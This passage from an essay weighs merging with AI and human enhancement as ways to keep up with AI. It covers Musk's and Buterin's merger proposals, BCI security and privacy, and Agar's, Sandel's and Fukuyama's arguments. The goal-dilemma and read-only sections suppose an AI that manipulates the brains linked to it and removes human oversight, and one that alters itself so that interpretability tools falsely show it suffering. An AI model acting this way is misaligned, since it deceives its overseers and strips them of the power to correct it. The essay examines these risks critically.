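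A person could supply data about their values by considering outcomes that an AI system proposes while an implant records how desirable each one seems. The system would then look for ways to bring about the highest-rated outcomes. But the brain may not store final values separately from habits and from things people want only as a means. *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* includes a more basic objection, that AI systems wouldn't struggle to understand human values anyway, and that the hard part is making them pursue any goal their makers choose. Chatbots can already describe what people care about in some detail, which supports this view. Even if brain data did help, a group of volunteers could provide it, and nobody else would need an implant.

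### A third layer of the brain

Merging is the only one of these proposals that would put an AI system inside the person it is supposed to serve. Musk's case for it relies on an analogy with the brain. The limbic system is a loose name for older parts of the brain involved in hunger, fear and pleasure. The cortex, the folded outer layer, does most of the planning, and much of its work goes toward satisfying the limbic system's drives. Musk expects AI to become a third layer that serves the cortex in the same way.

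The writer Tim Urban, whom niplav quotes at length, suggested in 2017 that people merged with an AI might experience its thinking as their own. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and someone whose AI layer solved a problem would likewise say "I got it". Disagreeing with the AI would feel like an internal debate.

The analogy is attractive because it seems to offer an example of a cleverer system serving a simpler one. But niplav objects that the limbic system isn't a more intelligent system searching for ways to achieve different goals, which is what people fear an AI might be. A craving for cake can be hard to resist, but the limbic system doesn't make long-term plans to outwit the cortex.

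Musk could answer that he compares the AI to the cortex, not to the limbic system. But the cortex has reasons to cooperate that an AI would lack. It develops in the same body as the limbic system and dies with it, whereas a company trains an AI system separately and can copy it onto other machines. The cortex also frustrates older drives, as when people diet, take vows of celibacy or use contraception. An AI that treated our wishes as we treat our appetites would indulge some of them and overrule others for our own good.

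Urban found the idea hard to accept until one night it "clicked" that the AI would be him. But a sense of ownership over the AI doesn't show which part of the merged mind made a decision. That feeling would be especially poor evidence if the AI could write to the brain having it.

### The goal dilemma

If an AI system's goals fit ours, merging adds little safety, because the same system would be safe on a separate computer. If they don't, a direct link gives the system access to the human judgement that is supposed to correct it. Humans have had long practice at resisting liars, but niplav doubts that their brains could withstand an attack on the neurons themselves. An AI that can write to the brain might make a bad plan feel like a good one. It would also have a motive to remove the person's influence, since almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can interrupt.

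The dilemma is weaker than it looks because niplav assumes that AI systems are maximizers, which pursue a goal as far as they can. A system might instead have goals that roughly match ours and accept correction when they don't. A quick way to correct such a system would be useful. But as niplav points out, a person at a keyboard can give the same corrections, so the safety comes from the system's willingness to accept them.

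A read-only link would avoid most of the danger, since the AI could study the person but couldn't alter any neurons. The AI might still manipulate what the person sees. In niplav's example, a researcher inspects an AI system's internals, and the system changes itself so that the researcher's tools seem to show it suffering from a lack of freedom. A read-only link also gives up much of the expected benefit of merging, because nothing from the AI would enter the mind as the person's own thought.

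### Correcting the machine at every step

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, hopes people can merge with AI gradually and stay in charge as they do. In a 2023 essay on defensive technology, he starts with ordinary tools, such as image editors in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a draft. BCIs would come next and shorten each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. If people gave feedback at each step, he argues, they would have less reason to hand long-range planning to the AI, and the AI would be less likely to act on its own in ways nobody wanted.

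Buterin told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours he worries that even if AI kills nobody and no dictator takes over, people might end up as pets, with no say in what happens. He expects some kind of superintelligence to run the world, and would rather it were human. But he said he could be totally wrong about how to get there, and that people should probably explore about ten paths at once.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that BCIs would arrive in time and compared a merged mind to an aeroplane built around a bird, which makes the same point as the cyborg horse. Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, whereas intelligence involves politics and deception, for which evolution has prepared humans well. He added that developers already build the aeroplane around the bird, since they train AI on terabytes of text and video that people made. This is a good reason to train AI on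 human material, but it doesn't explain why the finished system would need to keep consulting a particular human.

Competition is a bigger problem for Buterin's plan. He argues that in a competitive world, the side that hands all its decisions to AI will win. If so, that side will also beat merged people who insist on correcting each step. Wiblin concluded that governments would have to ban AI without a human component, which he called "a heavy lift". Earlier in the interview, Buterin had suggested that a BCI industry with billions of dollars behind it would have an incentive to argue that fully separate AI is the dangerous kind. But OpenAI builds separate AI and also invests in Merge Labs, so the industry may not lobby as he hopes.

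A faster link also doesn't give people more time to think. If an implant made overseers twice as fast, niplav writes, the advantage would disappear once the AI became twice as capable. Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second suggests a rough upper limit of ten yes-or-no answers a second. At that rate, an AI that made a thousand such decisions a second would have to make 990 of them without asking the person.

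Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, builds a formal model around a similar limit. The model assumes that any thinking that decides whether consent is valid must happen in the person's own brain. Let Φ be the brain's capacity to process information, F the flow between brain and machine, and C the amount of processing for genuine consent that the person can do. C rises with both Φ and F, but the brain has to handle the whole flow, so F can't exceed Φ:

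C = g(Φ, F) ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

The limit on the right depends only on the brain, so a more powerful machine doesn't raise it. Kitamura proposes enlarging the brain with laboratory-grown tissue, but the same person might not survive the change.

The model rests on an assumption rather than data, and anyone who regards the machine as part of the person will reject that assumption. A merged person might also stay in charge by setting general rules, much as a company's owners approve a strategy without checking every invoice. They would still need to know whether the AI was following those rules, and people who oversee AI without an implant have the same problem.

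Gradual merging could also weaken the judgement it depends on. If the AI can write to the brain, each new correction comes from a mind that earlier steps may have altered. Someone who has accepted nine small changes might accept a tenth they would have refused at the start. Ordinary experience changes people's minds too, so a change of view doesn't prove manipulation. One safeguard would be to let people without implants disconnect the system, but then they would be in charge, and merging wouldn't be what kept the AI safe.

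### The company behind the implant

Even an AI with no goals of its own would belong to somebody. BCIs in clinical use typically run on a nearby desktop computer, but Janjusevic (2026) notes that plans for commercial devices increasingly assume a connection to the cloud. Buterin says that an AI model running on a person's own hardware won't disappear or change unexpectedly and keeps their data private, but that people can run only fairly small models this way. Someone who merged with a leading model would have part of their mind in a company's data centre, where the company could retrain it, charge more for it or switch it off.

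The company would also influence what counts as the user's intention. Janjusevic imagines a user who thinks "grab" and an AI that works out the best movement, filling in whatever the noisy signal leaves out. Casey Harrell's speech implant already does something similar on a small scale when it chooses between words that sound alike, and he can correct its mistakes. As software fills in more, users will find it harder to tell whether it completed their intention or replaced it. Somebody at the company would also decide how to filter out fleeting thoughts and unconscious biases, which The Conversation says an interface would have to do.

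Implant makers already have extensive access to neural data, such as the recordings on which Neuralink trained its model. This access is not evidence of abuse, and advertising based on implant data is still a projection. The temptation is easy to see, though. Musk's companies sell both advertising and implants, and a company that could detect a user's interest before the user had decided anything would know more than it could learn from any record of clicks.

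In 2012, Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed that brain signals recorded through the scalp by cheap headsets could help an attacker guess private details, such as a person's bank, better than by chance. The attack narrowed down possible answers and didn't read thoughts in general. Haider argues in *Grey Matter's Grey Areas* that neural data is inextricably linked to a person's identity and thinking. If so, a leak could do lasting harm, because a victim can't replace their brain the way they can replace a bank card.

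### Security flaws and updates

A device that depends on a constant network connection gives attackers a way in. Cooley's *When thoughts go digital securing the rise of neurotechnology* (2026), a law firm's guide to the risks, compares BCIs to internet-connected household gadgets in this respect. Older wired implants connect to outside equipment when they transfer data or receive a software update, so attackers have fewer opportunities.

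In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) judge remote attacks a greater danger than physical tampering. An attacker might steal health information or cause a device to make a movement the user didn't intend. These are projected risks for future networked devices, based on a hypothetical threat model, rather than recorded attacks on patients. The attackers could also be AI systems. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed that AI systems can break into outside networks, though not that they can attack implants.

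Schroder and colleagues want implant makers to encrypt data going to and from the brain, limit network connections and strictly check who may change the software. They also want regulators to require updates that don't involve surgery, since patients could otherwise be stuck with a known flaw until their next operation. But whoever controls the updates can also change what the implant does, so even a secure update system leaves the user dependent on the maker.

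Buterin would like a security-focused open-source movement to lead BCI development instead of closed companies and venture capital funds. Outsiders could then inspect the code and perhaps maintain it if the maker failed. Open Knowledge Foundation's *Understanding the BCI stack where openness matters* (2026) describes a July 2026 panel at which Zoe Steine-Hanson of OpenBCI and Christoph Guger of g.tec, whose companies both make BCI equipment, argued that the right degree of openness differs between layers of the technology. For instance, publishing a decoder's code can help users, but publishing their brain recordings would compromise their privacy. Open code also can't protect users if the authorities forbid them to change it.

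### Implants under a repressive state

A government could order an implant's maker to hand over data or install an update, so the state could gain every power the maker has. Present surveillance mostly records what people say and do, which leaves dissidents free to think and plan in private. An implant that read thoughts could take away that freedom, and one that also wrote to the brain might weaken the wish to resist. A regime that could prevent opposition from forming might never fall. In a 2020 essay cited by niplav, Jack examines BCIs as a possible cause of stable global totalitarianism.

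This risk lies in the future, and its worst version is a long way off. Stimulators for Parkinson's disease already alter brain activity to relieve symptoms, but no existing implant can install a political belief. Speech implants still depend on the wearer's deliberate effort, and a prisoner could refuse to help train the decoder. But that protection may weaken. If a decoder trained on one person can work on another, as Neuralink's experiment suggests, future devices may need much less cooperation from the wearer.

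## Moderate or radical enhancement

Even an implant that nobody could hack, censor or switch off might leave its user worse off. Nicholas Agar argues that people who enhanced themselves far beyond human limits would lose much of what they now value, and that machines could supply most of what they hoped to gain. He recommends modest improvements instead. His argument is a good one against enhancing ourselves to keep pace with AI, but it depends on machines working for people.

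### What Agar accepts and what he rejects

Agar measures enhancement against what people can do now. Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021) gives Agar's examples from *Humanity's End* (2010). Enhancement is radical if it produces an intellect far beyond Einstein's, a sprinter far faster than Usain Bolt, or a life much longer than Jeanne Calment's 122 years. Genetic changes that made an ordinary person about as good as today's elite athletes would be moderate.

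The boundary between moderate and radical enhancement is vague. Blackford accepts that people could argue over whether a drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds was a radical enhancement, but not over whether running like a cheetah would be. McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, complains that Agar's later book leaves readers wondering where the limits of moderate enhancement lie. The vagueness matters less for keeping pace with AI, because a gain of five IQ points is clearly moderate and matching a superhuman AI would clearly be radical.

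Agar sees no moral difference in principle between improving a child's genes and improving the child's environment, so he rejects the complaints that genetic enhancement is less natural or less fair. He is concerned with how far the enhancement goes. He presumes that moderate enhancement is acceptable unless there is a good enough reason against it.

His case against radical enhancement is mostly about prudential value, meaning whether the change is good for the person who undergoes it. A change can be morally permissible and still be bad for that person.

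### Goods inside and outside an activity

Agar borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods, which John Danaher explains in *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. The prize money a good chess player may win is an external good because it is a result of playing. Planning an attack and thinking through an endgame are internal goods because they are part of playing.

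The objective ideal, as Agar calls it, values enhancement only for the external goods it brings, so greater ability is always better, though each further gain might add less. He names Kurzweil among its supporters. Agar's own anthropocentric ideal also counts internal goods, which can grow with ability up to a point and then shrink. For example, an extra 100 IQ points might improve someone's life, but an extra 500 might make it worse. Agar doesn't claim that every ability has such a turning point. He thinks people should consider both ideals.

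Agar explains the decline in terms of veridical engagement, the ability to imagine an activity more or less accurately from the inside. He relies on simulation theory, according to which people understand one another by running through similar mental processes themselves. An amateur can read Garry Kasparov's notes on a game and follow his reasoning, and Kasparov was once a beginner too. But nobody can imagine thinking like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997 and examined 200 million positions a second. Agar thinks this is why people still prefer to watch human champions.

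His other example is the marathon. Haile Gebrselassie's time of 2:03:59 in Berlin in 2008 started a debate about whether anyone would soon run one in under two hours. Agar contrasts Gebrselassie with imagined runners who replace their haemoglobin with respirocytes, tiny robots that have not yet been built. These runners could sprint for 15 minutes or more, and might need a 262-mile race to challenge them. Agar suspects that people today would find such a race less exciting. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), Danaher replies that he can imagine running fast and running for a long time, so he can probably imagine both together. He agrees with Agar about chess computers.

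Danaher also objects that Agar explains what interests people without showing what they ought to value. Agar's examples are also mostly about spectators, whereas someone considering enhancement wants to know what it would be like to take part. Agar accepts that enhanced people might find their new abilities thrilling. To justify refusing those abilities, he has to argue that people should choose according to their current values.

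He bases that argument on what he calls transformative change, which alters how someone evaluates a wide range of their own experiences, beliefs and achievements. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, for example, aliens turn humans into emotionless "pod people" who are quite content and want to convert everyone else. McBain explains that such a change can be rationally irreversible, because the person may no longer be able to see that it was an error. If so, a radically enhanced person's enthusiasm would be weak evidence that an ordinary person should make the same change.

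### The choice as a decision tree

Agar's argument runs as follows:

1. Radical enhancement would cost people many of the internal goods of their present activities.
2. Some external goods, such as a cure for cancer, might be worth that loss.
3. Machines are more likely to deliver those external goods, because engineers don't have to fit them into a living body (the point of Agar's pyramid example).
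4. People who enhance themselves moderately, or not at all, keep their internal goods.
5. So moderate enhancement is the better bet.

Danaher presents this as a decision tree. People first choose between radical enhancement and moderate or no enhancement. Either choice can then lead to a future in which they secure the great external goods or one in which they don't.

| Choice | External goods not secured | External goods secured |
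|---|---|---|
| Radical enhancement | **A:** internal goods lost, nothing great gained | **B:** internal goods lost, external goods gained |
| Moderate or no enhancement | **C:** internal goods kept, nothing great gained | **D:** both kinds of good |

Danaher suggests that moderate enhancement may dominate, meaning it would be the better choice whatever happens. D is better than B, and C is better than A. But B could be better than C, for example if radical enhancement produced a cure that machines failed to find, so the probabilities matter.

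Let I be the value of the internal goods, E the value of the external goods, p the chance of getting E through radical enhancement and q the chance of getting it through machines. Moderate enhancement has the higher expected value if

I + qE > pE, which is the same as I > (p − q)E.

If machines are at least as likely to succeed as radically enhanced people, the right-hand side is zero or negative and moderate enhancement is better. If radically enhanced people are more likely to succeed, the answer depends on how much more likely. Suppose that I is 10, E is 100 and p is 50 percent. If q is 45 percent, the right-hand side is 5 and moderate enhancement is better. If q is 30 percent, it is 20 and radical enhancement is better. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that Agar's argument works only if machines are nearly as likely to succeed as enhanced people, or more likely.

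That could soon be a safe assumption for most research, because AI is improving much faster than people are. AI therefore strengthens Agar's third step, but it may weaken his fourth. People kept playing chess after Deep Blue because a game needs only players, whereas a scientist usually needs an employer who wants human research. Agar also worries that radically enhanced scientists would produce theories that their unenhanced colleagues had to accept without understanding. A superhuman AI could put everyone in that position. People would then lose some of the internal goods of science whether or not they enhanced themselves, and Agar couldn't count that loss against radical enhancement alone.

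### Five IQ points and a hundredfold gain

Embryo selection might add five IQ points, which would not affect people's internal goods. Someone who gained five points could still enjoy the same books and friends as everyone else, but would remain far less intelligent than a superhuman AI.

A much larger gain might close the gap for a while. Suppose an enhanced person could complete tasks 100 times as long as before, a gain of about 6.6 doublings. AI would make the same gain in about 27 months if the length of tasks it can complete doubled every four months, or in a little under four years if it doubled every seven. The person would then need another enhancement of the same size to keep up.

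Agar worries about endless enhancement even without a race. Children outgrow many of their interests, but their values usually become fairly stable in adulthood. If it is always good for people to become cleverer, their values may never settle in this way. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies thinks people could manage this risk. He imagines an infinitely long beach that gets slightly better with every step. Walking forever would be silly, but most people could choose a good enough spot and sit down, even if the choice was a little arbitrary.

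Davies's answer works for someone who enhances for pleasure, but someone trying to keep pace with AI can't choose where to stop, because AI will have improved again by the next year. Competition among people could have a similar effect. The philosopher Robert Sparrow expects each enhanced generation to make the previous one obsolete.

The hundredfold gain could also damage the relationships that people hoped to protect. In *Humanity's End*, Agar imagines one member of a couple getting a radical cognitive enhancement and finding their shared interests too simple to enjoy. If both are enhanced, he expects their interests to diverge. He gives no evidence for the second prediction, and Davies doubts it. A music lover might tire of Bach but would probably still love music, so two enhanced music lovers could still share it. Couples of unequal ability could also still enjoy food, sex, travel and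 conversation together. Davies nevertheless thinks the risk is real, because radical enhancement would create a bigger gap in ability than any couple has faced.

### Values people have now and goods they might discover

A radically enhanced person might discover internal goods that nobody can now imagine. If these goods have value N, moderate enhancement is better only if I − N > (p − q)E, so a large enough N would reverse Agar's conclusion. Danaher replies that these goods are entirely unknown, so it may be better to stick with what people know. But children know very little about adult pleasures, and few people think they should therefore refuse to grow up.

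In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), Agar says most children want to grow up and do what their parents do, so parents should protect the interests of the adult the child will become. An eight-year-old shouldn't marry or join the army, however persuasive the child's reasons. Adults who don't expect radical enhancement have no such future self to consider, so they can ignore the opinion of an imagined posthuman who would find their marriage or their love of Jane Austen's novels worthless.

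This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since whether to expect radical enhancement is the decision at issue. An adult who wanted it as much as a child wants to grow up would have the future self that Agar says others lack. He partly allows for this, writing that radical enhancement is irrational for "the vast majority of us". He also says that being posthuman is not objectively inferior, and neither is being a chimpanzee, but he thinks that becoming either would be a mistake for him, given his own values.

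Blackford agrees that people may have to choose by their present values, but points out that those values include some openness to change. Some people are dissatisfied with parts of human nature, such as its violence, and would like to moderate them. Blackford still recommends going step by step, even for those who hope to achieve radical enhancement eventually, because it is so unlike ordinary changes.

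Davies examines how much weight existing values deserve. He begins with the philosopher G.A. Cohen's idea of conservative bias, a preference for valuable things that already exist over better ones that could replace them. On this view, someone has a reason not to destroy a beautiful statue even to make room for a finer one. Davies finds the bias most convincing for relationships, because a person who would drop a friend for a slightly better one doesn't understand friendship.

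He concludes that the bias gives only a pro tanto reason against cognitive enhancement, one that other reasons can outweigh. The power that makes radical enhancement a threat to people's values could also bring great benefits. He also thinks Agar should talk about personal values rather than human ones. A young radical who fears turning into her ruthlessly capitalist father has reason to resist, even though capitalist values are human values. Someone who dislikes who they are, or cares little for their present relationships, may have little reason to stay the same.

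This makes Agar's argument weaker but more plausible. It no longer shows that everyone should refuse radical enhancement, but it gives people who love their lives a reason to demand a very large benefit first. Keeping level with AI for two to four years seems too small a benefit.

### Reaching radical levels by moderate steps

In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) accepts most of Agar's criticisms but proposes a gradual way to reach radical enhancement. Each generation would enhance itself moderately and live with the results until they became normal. The next generation would then decide whether to add another moderate improvement. Eventually people would have abilities that seem radical today, though nobody would have changed radically within their own lifetime.

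A late generation would still inherit a large total improvement, so Brennan adds conditions. New enhancements should have only moderate effects compared with a person's baseline, measured at age two or later. Any enhancement that would change an adult too much has to be made before birth or in early childhood, when a person has few memories or settled values to lose. If the only available next enhancement is radical, Brennan says society should not adopt it.

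In his letter, Agar replies to Danaher's earlier suggestion that change could be gradual. He argues that dementia is frightening when it comes on suddenly, but people should try to prevent it even if it comes on slowly. Davies offers a closer parallel, in which a young couple deeply in love go into politics and drift apart over the years until their marriage is only for show. By the end they regret nothing, but if they could have foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reasons to prevent it.

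In both examples people live through the loss themselves, while Brennan imagines it spread over generations. He admits that humanity would still lose something, because distant descendants might care as little about our achievements as we do about those of *Homo erectus*. But he thinks the loss could be acceptable as part of growth that each generation chose and could have stopped. Agar is less hostile to this route than the dementia example suggests. Davies notes that in *Humanity's End* Agar writes with some approval of gradual change that would let people still relate to their former selves, their children and their fellow citizens.

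Critics can also ask where moderate enhancement ends and radical enhancement begins, much as philosophers ask how many grains of sand make a heap. Brennan answers that people can recognise a heap without counting the grains. He lists signs of radical enhancement, such as an ability that no unenhanced human could have or a breakdown in understanding between enhanced and unenhanced people.

Weak transhumanism may be the best way to become radically enhanced, but it is too slow to keep pace with AI. Even if each generation doubled its abilities, which is more than a moderate enhancement, a hundredfold gain would take about seven generations, or 175 years at 25 years each. At its recent pace, AI would need 27 months for the same gain. Brennan's safeguards also rely on long pauses in which people can study the effects and vote on whether to continue, and a society trying to keep up with AI would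 be under pressure to skip those pauses.

### Whether the person survives

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether someone who merged with AI would still exist afterwards. The answer depends on what a person is. If a person is a particular living brain, an implant that works alongside healthy neurons doesn't threaten their survival, but replacing enough of the brain with chips would kill them, even if what remained had the same memories and personality. If a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, they may survive the change of material, but a drastic upgrade could alter the pattern so much that they no longer exist.

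Philosophers haven't settled which view is right, so Schneider recommends caution about replacing or drastically changing much of the brain. She also points out that nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness. If a company's customers still passed every test of memory and reasoning, that wouldn't show that they had survived or could feel anything.

Agar raises a different worry about identity. According to McBain, Agar thinks radical enhancement would probably end the existence of the humans who undergo it, partly because they would stop valuing their old memories and lose their links to the past. Davies explains that Agar is asking what makes a person's continued existence worth having, rather than whether the same individual technically persists. A merged person could therefore survive by Schneider's tests but lose everything that made survival attractive.

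Neither worry applies to an implant that lets its user move a cursor, because it replaces no neurons and leaves the user's values alone. Both become serious if people merge with AI to the point where most of their thinking is artificial. People want such a merger to keep their place in the future, so it would fail if someone else took that place. Kurzweil is untroubled by a mostly nonbiological successor, but people who want to be part of that future themselves should be troubled by it.

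### When machines don't share their results

Agar's bet assumes that people would receive the cures and other goods that machines produce. A company might keep the benefits of its AI for itself, or an AI system might pursue aims of its own. Either would lower q, the chance of getting the external goods without radical enhancement.

If a company is withholding the benefits, the remedy is a legal or political claim to those benefits. If the AI itself is hostile, the external good at stake may be survival. Agar allows for such emergencies in his letter, saying that people should have posthuman children if that is "the only way to avoid the apocalypse". He also agrees that it makes sense to jump from an out-of-control car heading for a cliff, although the jump could be fatal.

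These concessions show that Agar doesn't rule out radical enhancement in every circumstance. If the formula keeps I at 10 and sets the value of survival at 1,000 and q at zero, radical enhancement is the better choice when it has more than a 1 percent chance of working. But q is zero only if nothing else could help, and the same money and scientists might do more good by making AI safer or delaying it. The enhancement also has to arrive in time, and no existing method gives good reason to expect that it will.

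Even if radical enhancement worked, its benefits might not be shared. If Agar is right that radical enhancement changes people's values, the enhanced protectors might stop caring about the people they were supposed to protect. Ordinary humans would then have to trust two kinds of superior mind, AI and enhanced humans. Supporters could enhance only people with strong loyalties, but they would need a way to check that those loyalties had survived.

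### What a moderate policy can do for the four goals

Moderate enhancement can help people a little in staying employable. A safe drug or implant that improved concentration might make someone better at work that people still do more cheaply than machines. But moderate enhancement can't keep up as the machines improve.

A small enhancement could help an auditor of AI systems catch a few more mistakes. Agar's preference for external machines suggests that monitoring tools are a better investment, since improving them can help every auditor without changing anyone's brain.

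Moderate enhancement gives nobody more authority over AI, but it has an advantage over radical enhancement for control because moderately enhanced overseers would probably still want much the same things as the people they represent.

Moderate enhancement best fits the last goal, a sense of agency and standing, because it lets people keep pursuing plans they recognise as their own. Radical enhancement could endanger the standing of people who don't have it. Agar fears that it would create "post-persons" with a higher moral status than ordinary people, and that post-persons might sacrifice ordinary people for their own purposes, as scientists now sacrifice animals. Brennan notes that post-persons might instead decide that everyone was equal, but ordinary people would have no way to ensure this. A moderate policy avoids that risk by keeping people's abilities fairly close, though agency and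 standing don't require any enhancement.

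## The bioconservative case against entering the race

Unlike Agar, who objects to enhancement that goes too far, bioconservatives object to joining the race at all. They think the wish to get ahead is a bad reason to alter a person, and that everyone who enhances themselves makes it harder for others to refuse. The label comes from their opponents, who use it derisively, according to *Being at home in the world*. Bioconservatives generally welcome medicine, which would include implants that restore speech or movement. Their best-known arguments date from the early 2000s and concerned drugs, hormones and genes. Their opponents can now reply that humans need enhancement to keep pace with superhuman AI, an argument that was much less pressing then.

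### Ambitious parents and the drive to mastery

The political philosopher Michael Sandel uses height as an example. Since the 1980s, doctors have given growth hormone to children whose bodies make too little of it. The hormone also makes healthy children taller, and *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004) reports that by 1996 this off-label use made up 40 percent of prescriptions. When some children grow taller, the others become shorter by comparison, so their parents may want the treatment too. Families could end up paying a great deal without changing which children are taller than others.

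Sandel describes this as a "hormonal arms race", but he doesn't think it settles the matter. A government could subsidise the hormone for poor families and tax the parents who buy extra height. He wants to know what would still be wrong with enhancement if it were safe and fairly shared. His answer runs roughly like this:

1. People's talents are partly gifts, which they neither earned nor fully control.
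2. Appreciating this keeps people humble, limits what others can blame them for, and gives the lucky a reason to share with the unlucky.
3. Enhancement expresses a drive to master human nature, and this drive destroys the appreciation.
4. So people should resist enhancement, even when it is safe and available to everyone.

Sandel illustrates the second premise with sport. A coach today can blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, and a future coach might blame the player for being too short. On some teams, players already criticise teammates for "playing naked" if they take the field without stimulants. Sandel also fears that people who chose their talents would feel they owed nothing to those who did badly, though he admits this is more speculative.

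The weakest part of Sandel's argument is his fear that enhancement would make people less willing to share with the less fortunate. A child whose parents paid for a better memory did nothing to earn it, so the child's talents would still be a matter of luck. Transhumanists can also object that disease is as much a part of nature as talent. Sandel answers that healing honours nature, but he needs a further standard to tell which natural limits deserve respect.

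*Sandel against enhancement*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, suggests that Sandel's arguments are persuasive because they target competitive motives. Someone who wants a better memory to enjoy long novels isn't competing with anyone. Even if the arguments are limited to competitive motives, they still apply to keeping pace with AI, which is competitive by definition.

AI does change what is wrong with the motive, though. A programmer who gets an implant because she fears losing her job is hardly trying to master nature. Sandel's remarks on students who take Ritalin to do well in exams describe her better. He calls their drug use "a bid for compliance", a way of meeting a competitive society's demands. The programmer would be complying with a standard that AI companies set and keep raising.

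### Choices that become compulsory in practice

Sandel served on the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush and was first chaired by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass. According to The New York Sun's *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*, Sandel's essay grew out of a paper he wrote for the council's report. That report, *Beyond Therapy* (2003), looks more closely at how people can lose freedom even when nobody forces them to do anything. If most children took drugs to improve their memory, other parents might see a mother who refused to give them to her child as neglectful. An American football player who faces opponents on steroids risks injury if he doesn't take them too.

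The council's argument about competition and conformity has four steps:

1. People who are free to use an enhancement will often do so to gain an advantage or avoid a disadvantage.
2. Once most people use it, abstaining costs so much that using it becomes "practically mandatory".
3. Most people will choose the same few qualities, because competition and fashion reward them.
4. So free individual choices can leave everyone with less freedom and less variety.

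The council compares the result to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person's gain adds to a shared loss. It thinks enhancement might raise the floor of human possibility while lowering the ceiling. It also expects people's desires to grow with the means of satisfying them, so that each improvement makes them want more.

Libertarians answer, as the council acknowledges, that the coercion people should fear is a government telling them what they may do with their own bodies. New technologies also get cheaper, so poor people may gain from enhancement even if the gap between rich and poor widens. The libertarian answer works well for enhancements that people can refuse without losing much. It is less convincing when refusing means losing a job, because an expectation that everyone will be enhanced can, like a ban, leave someone with only one real option.

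AI could worsen both the pressure and the sameness. Workers competing with the same few models would need the same few abilities, and workers who merge with AI might buy their extra abilities from the same companies. In *Phrenology for the Twenty-First Century*, Checketts (2023) responds to bioethicists who discuss using AI-driven brain interfaces to correct attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in children. He argues that an algorithm has to turn differences between minds into numbers, and so treats difference as deviation from a norm. He accepts that giving children an advantage might serve their interests, but calls a society that works this way "bleakly dystopian".

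Checketts overstates what algorithms must do, since a speech decoder adapts to the person using it. But somebody still has to choose the goal towards which a device adjusts a child's brain, and it usually won't be the child. Checketts also doubts that a mind can fully interface with a computer. If he is right, parents could put their children through this without gaining the advantage they wanted.

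The council also asks whether chips that downloaded a physics textbook into the brain would make anyone "a knower of physics", a question much like the one about the Portuguese dictionary on a chip. Someone who used such a chip to check what AI systems do would still have to decide whether to trust its answers.

### Equal standing

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who also sat on the council, thinks the first victim of enhancement might be political equality. Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, points out that when Thomas Jefferson wrote that "all men are created equal", women and black people didn't count. Societies slowly accepted that being human is enough to entitle a person to equal rights. His argument is:

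1. Equal rights rest on the belief that all people share a human essence that matters more than differences in looks or intelligence.
2. Enhancement on the scale transhumanists want would modify that essence.
3. So it would endanger equal rights, because enhanced people might claim more than those they left behind.

Fukuyama connects this to competition by asking, "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?" *All Too Human*, the In These Times review of his book, summarises his fear that the enhanced will come to see themselves as "natural aristocrats". He may have become less worried since. *Fukuyama v. Fukuyama*, in First Things, criticises him for now disregarding the restraints on technology that he once wanted.

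Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and leading transhumanist, answered him the same year in *Transhumanism* (2004). Bostrom doubts that a unique human essence exists, since the human gene pool is always changing, and argues that equal worth can't depend on one even if it does. We wouldn't, he says, deny moral standing to a conscious visitor from outer space who could make moral choices just because she wasn't human. Liberal democracies claim only that people are equal under the law, not that they are equally able, and enhanced people could have that equality too. If "essence" just means the capacity for moral agency, then better memory or longer life wouldn't remove it.

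Bostrom has the stronger philosophical argument, but Fukuyama's political fear is still reasonable, because laws protect weaker people only while the powerful obey them. Bostrom accepts that discrimination against or in favour of enhanced people is a real danger, and wants enhancements to be as widely available and affordable as possible.

Ordinary people who fear that AI will make them count for less can use Bostrom's principle to defend their equality without changing their brains. But they would still need enough political power to make others respect it.

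### Children designed by others, and knowing when to stop

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to one generation designing the next. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, he argues that people have to see their lives as their own making in order to regard themselves as free and equal. A daughter can challenge and reject her upbringing when she grows up, but she can't do the same with genes her parents chose for a purpose, so their choice gives them a kind of power over her that she can never undo or have over them. Habermas concludes that parents shouldn't genetically enhance their children, though he allows interventions to prevent serious diseases that any child would presumably want to avoid.

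Sandel rejects this kind of argument because a child whose parents leave everything to chance doesn't choose her genes either. Agar offers another reply in his early defence of "liberal eugenics", which Sandel quotes. Parents could choose only traits that are useful in many different lives, and general intelligence seems to be one. Habermas's objection is stronger when parents want a child to do a particular job, and keeping pace with AI comes close to that. Parents who choose an embryo in 2026 for the labour market of 2050 are designing a child around a forecast that may be wrong long before she starts work.

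The environmental writer Bill McKibben reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Enough*, also from 2003. He argues that people in rich societies already have the abilities a good life needs. He also argues that a competition to improve children has no natural end, and that each round makes it harder for people to feel that their achievements are their own, so societies should not start one. A transhumanist can answer that someone losing their memory in old age doesn't have enough, and that previous generations could have said living to 50 was enough. McKibben could accept treatment for memory loss without giving up his argument against competition. But AI is a serious difficulty for him, because whether people have "enough" for security depends on what they are up against.

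### The necessity reply

Some supporters of merging say that people no longer have the luxury of refusing. Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that any future without a merge means conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", as Torres quotes him in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. Kurzweil's version, which Torres quotes in the Nation, is that people who don't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". The reasoning is:

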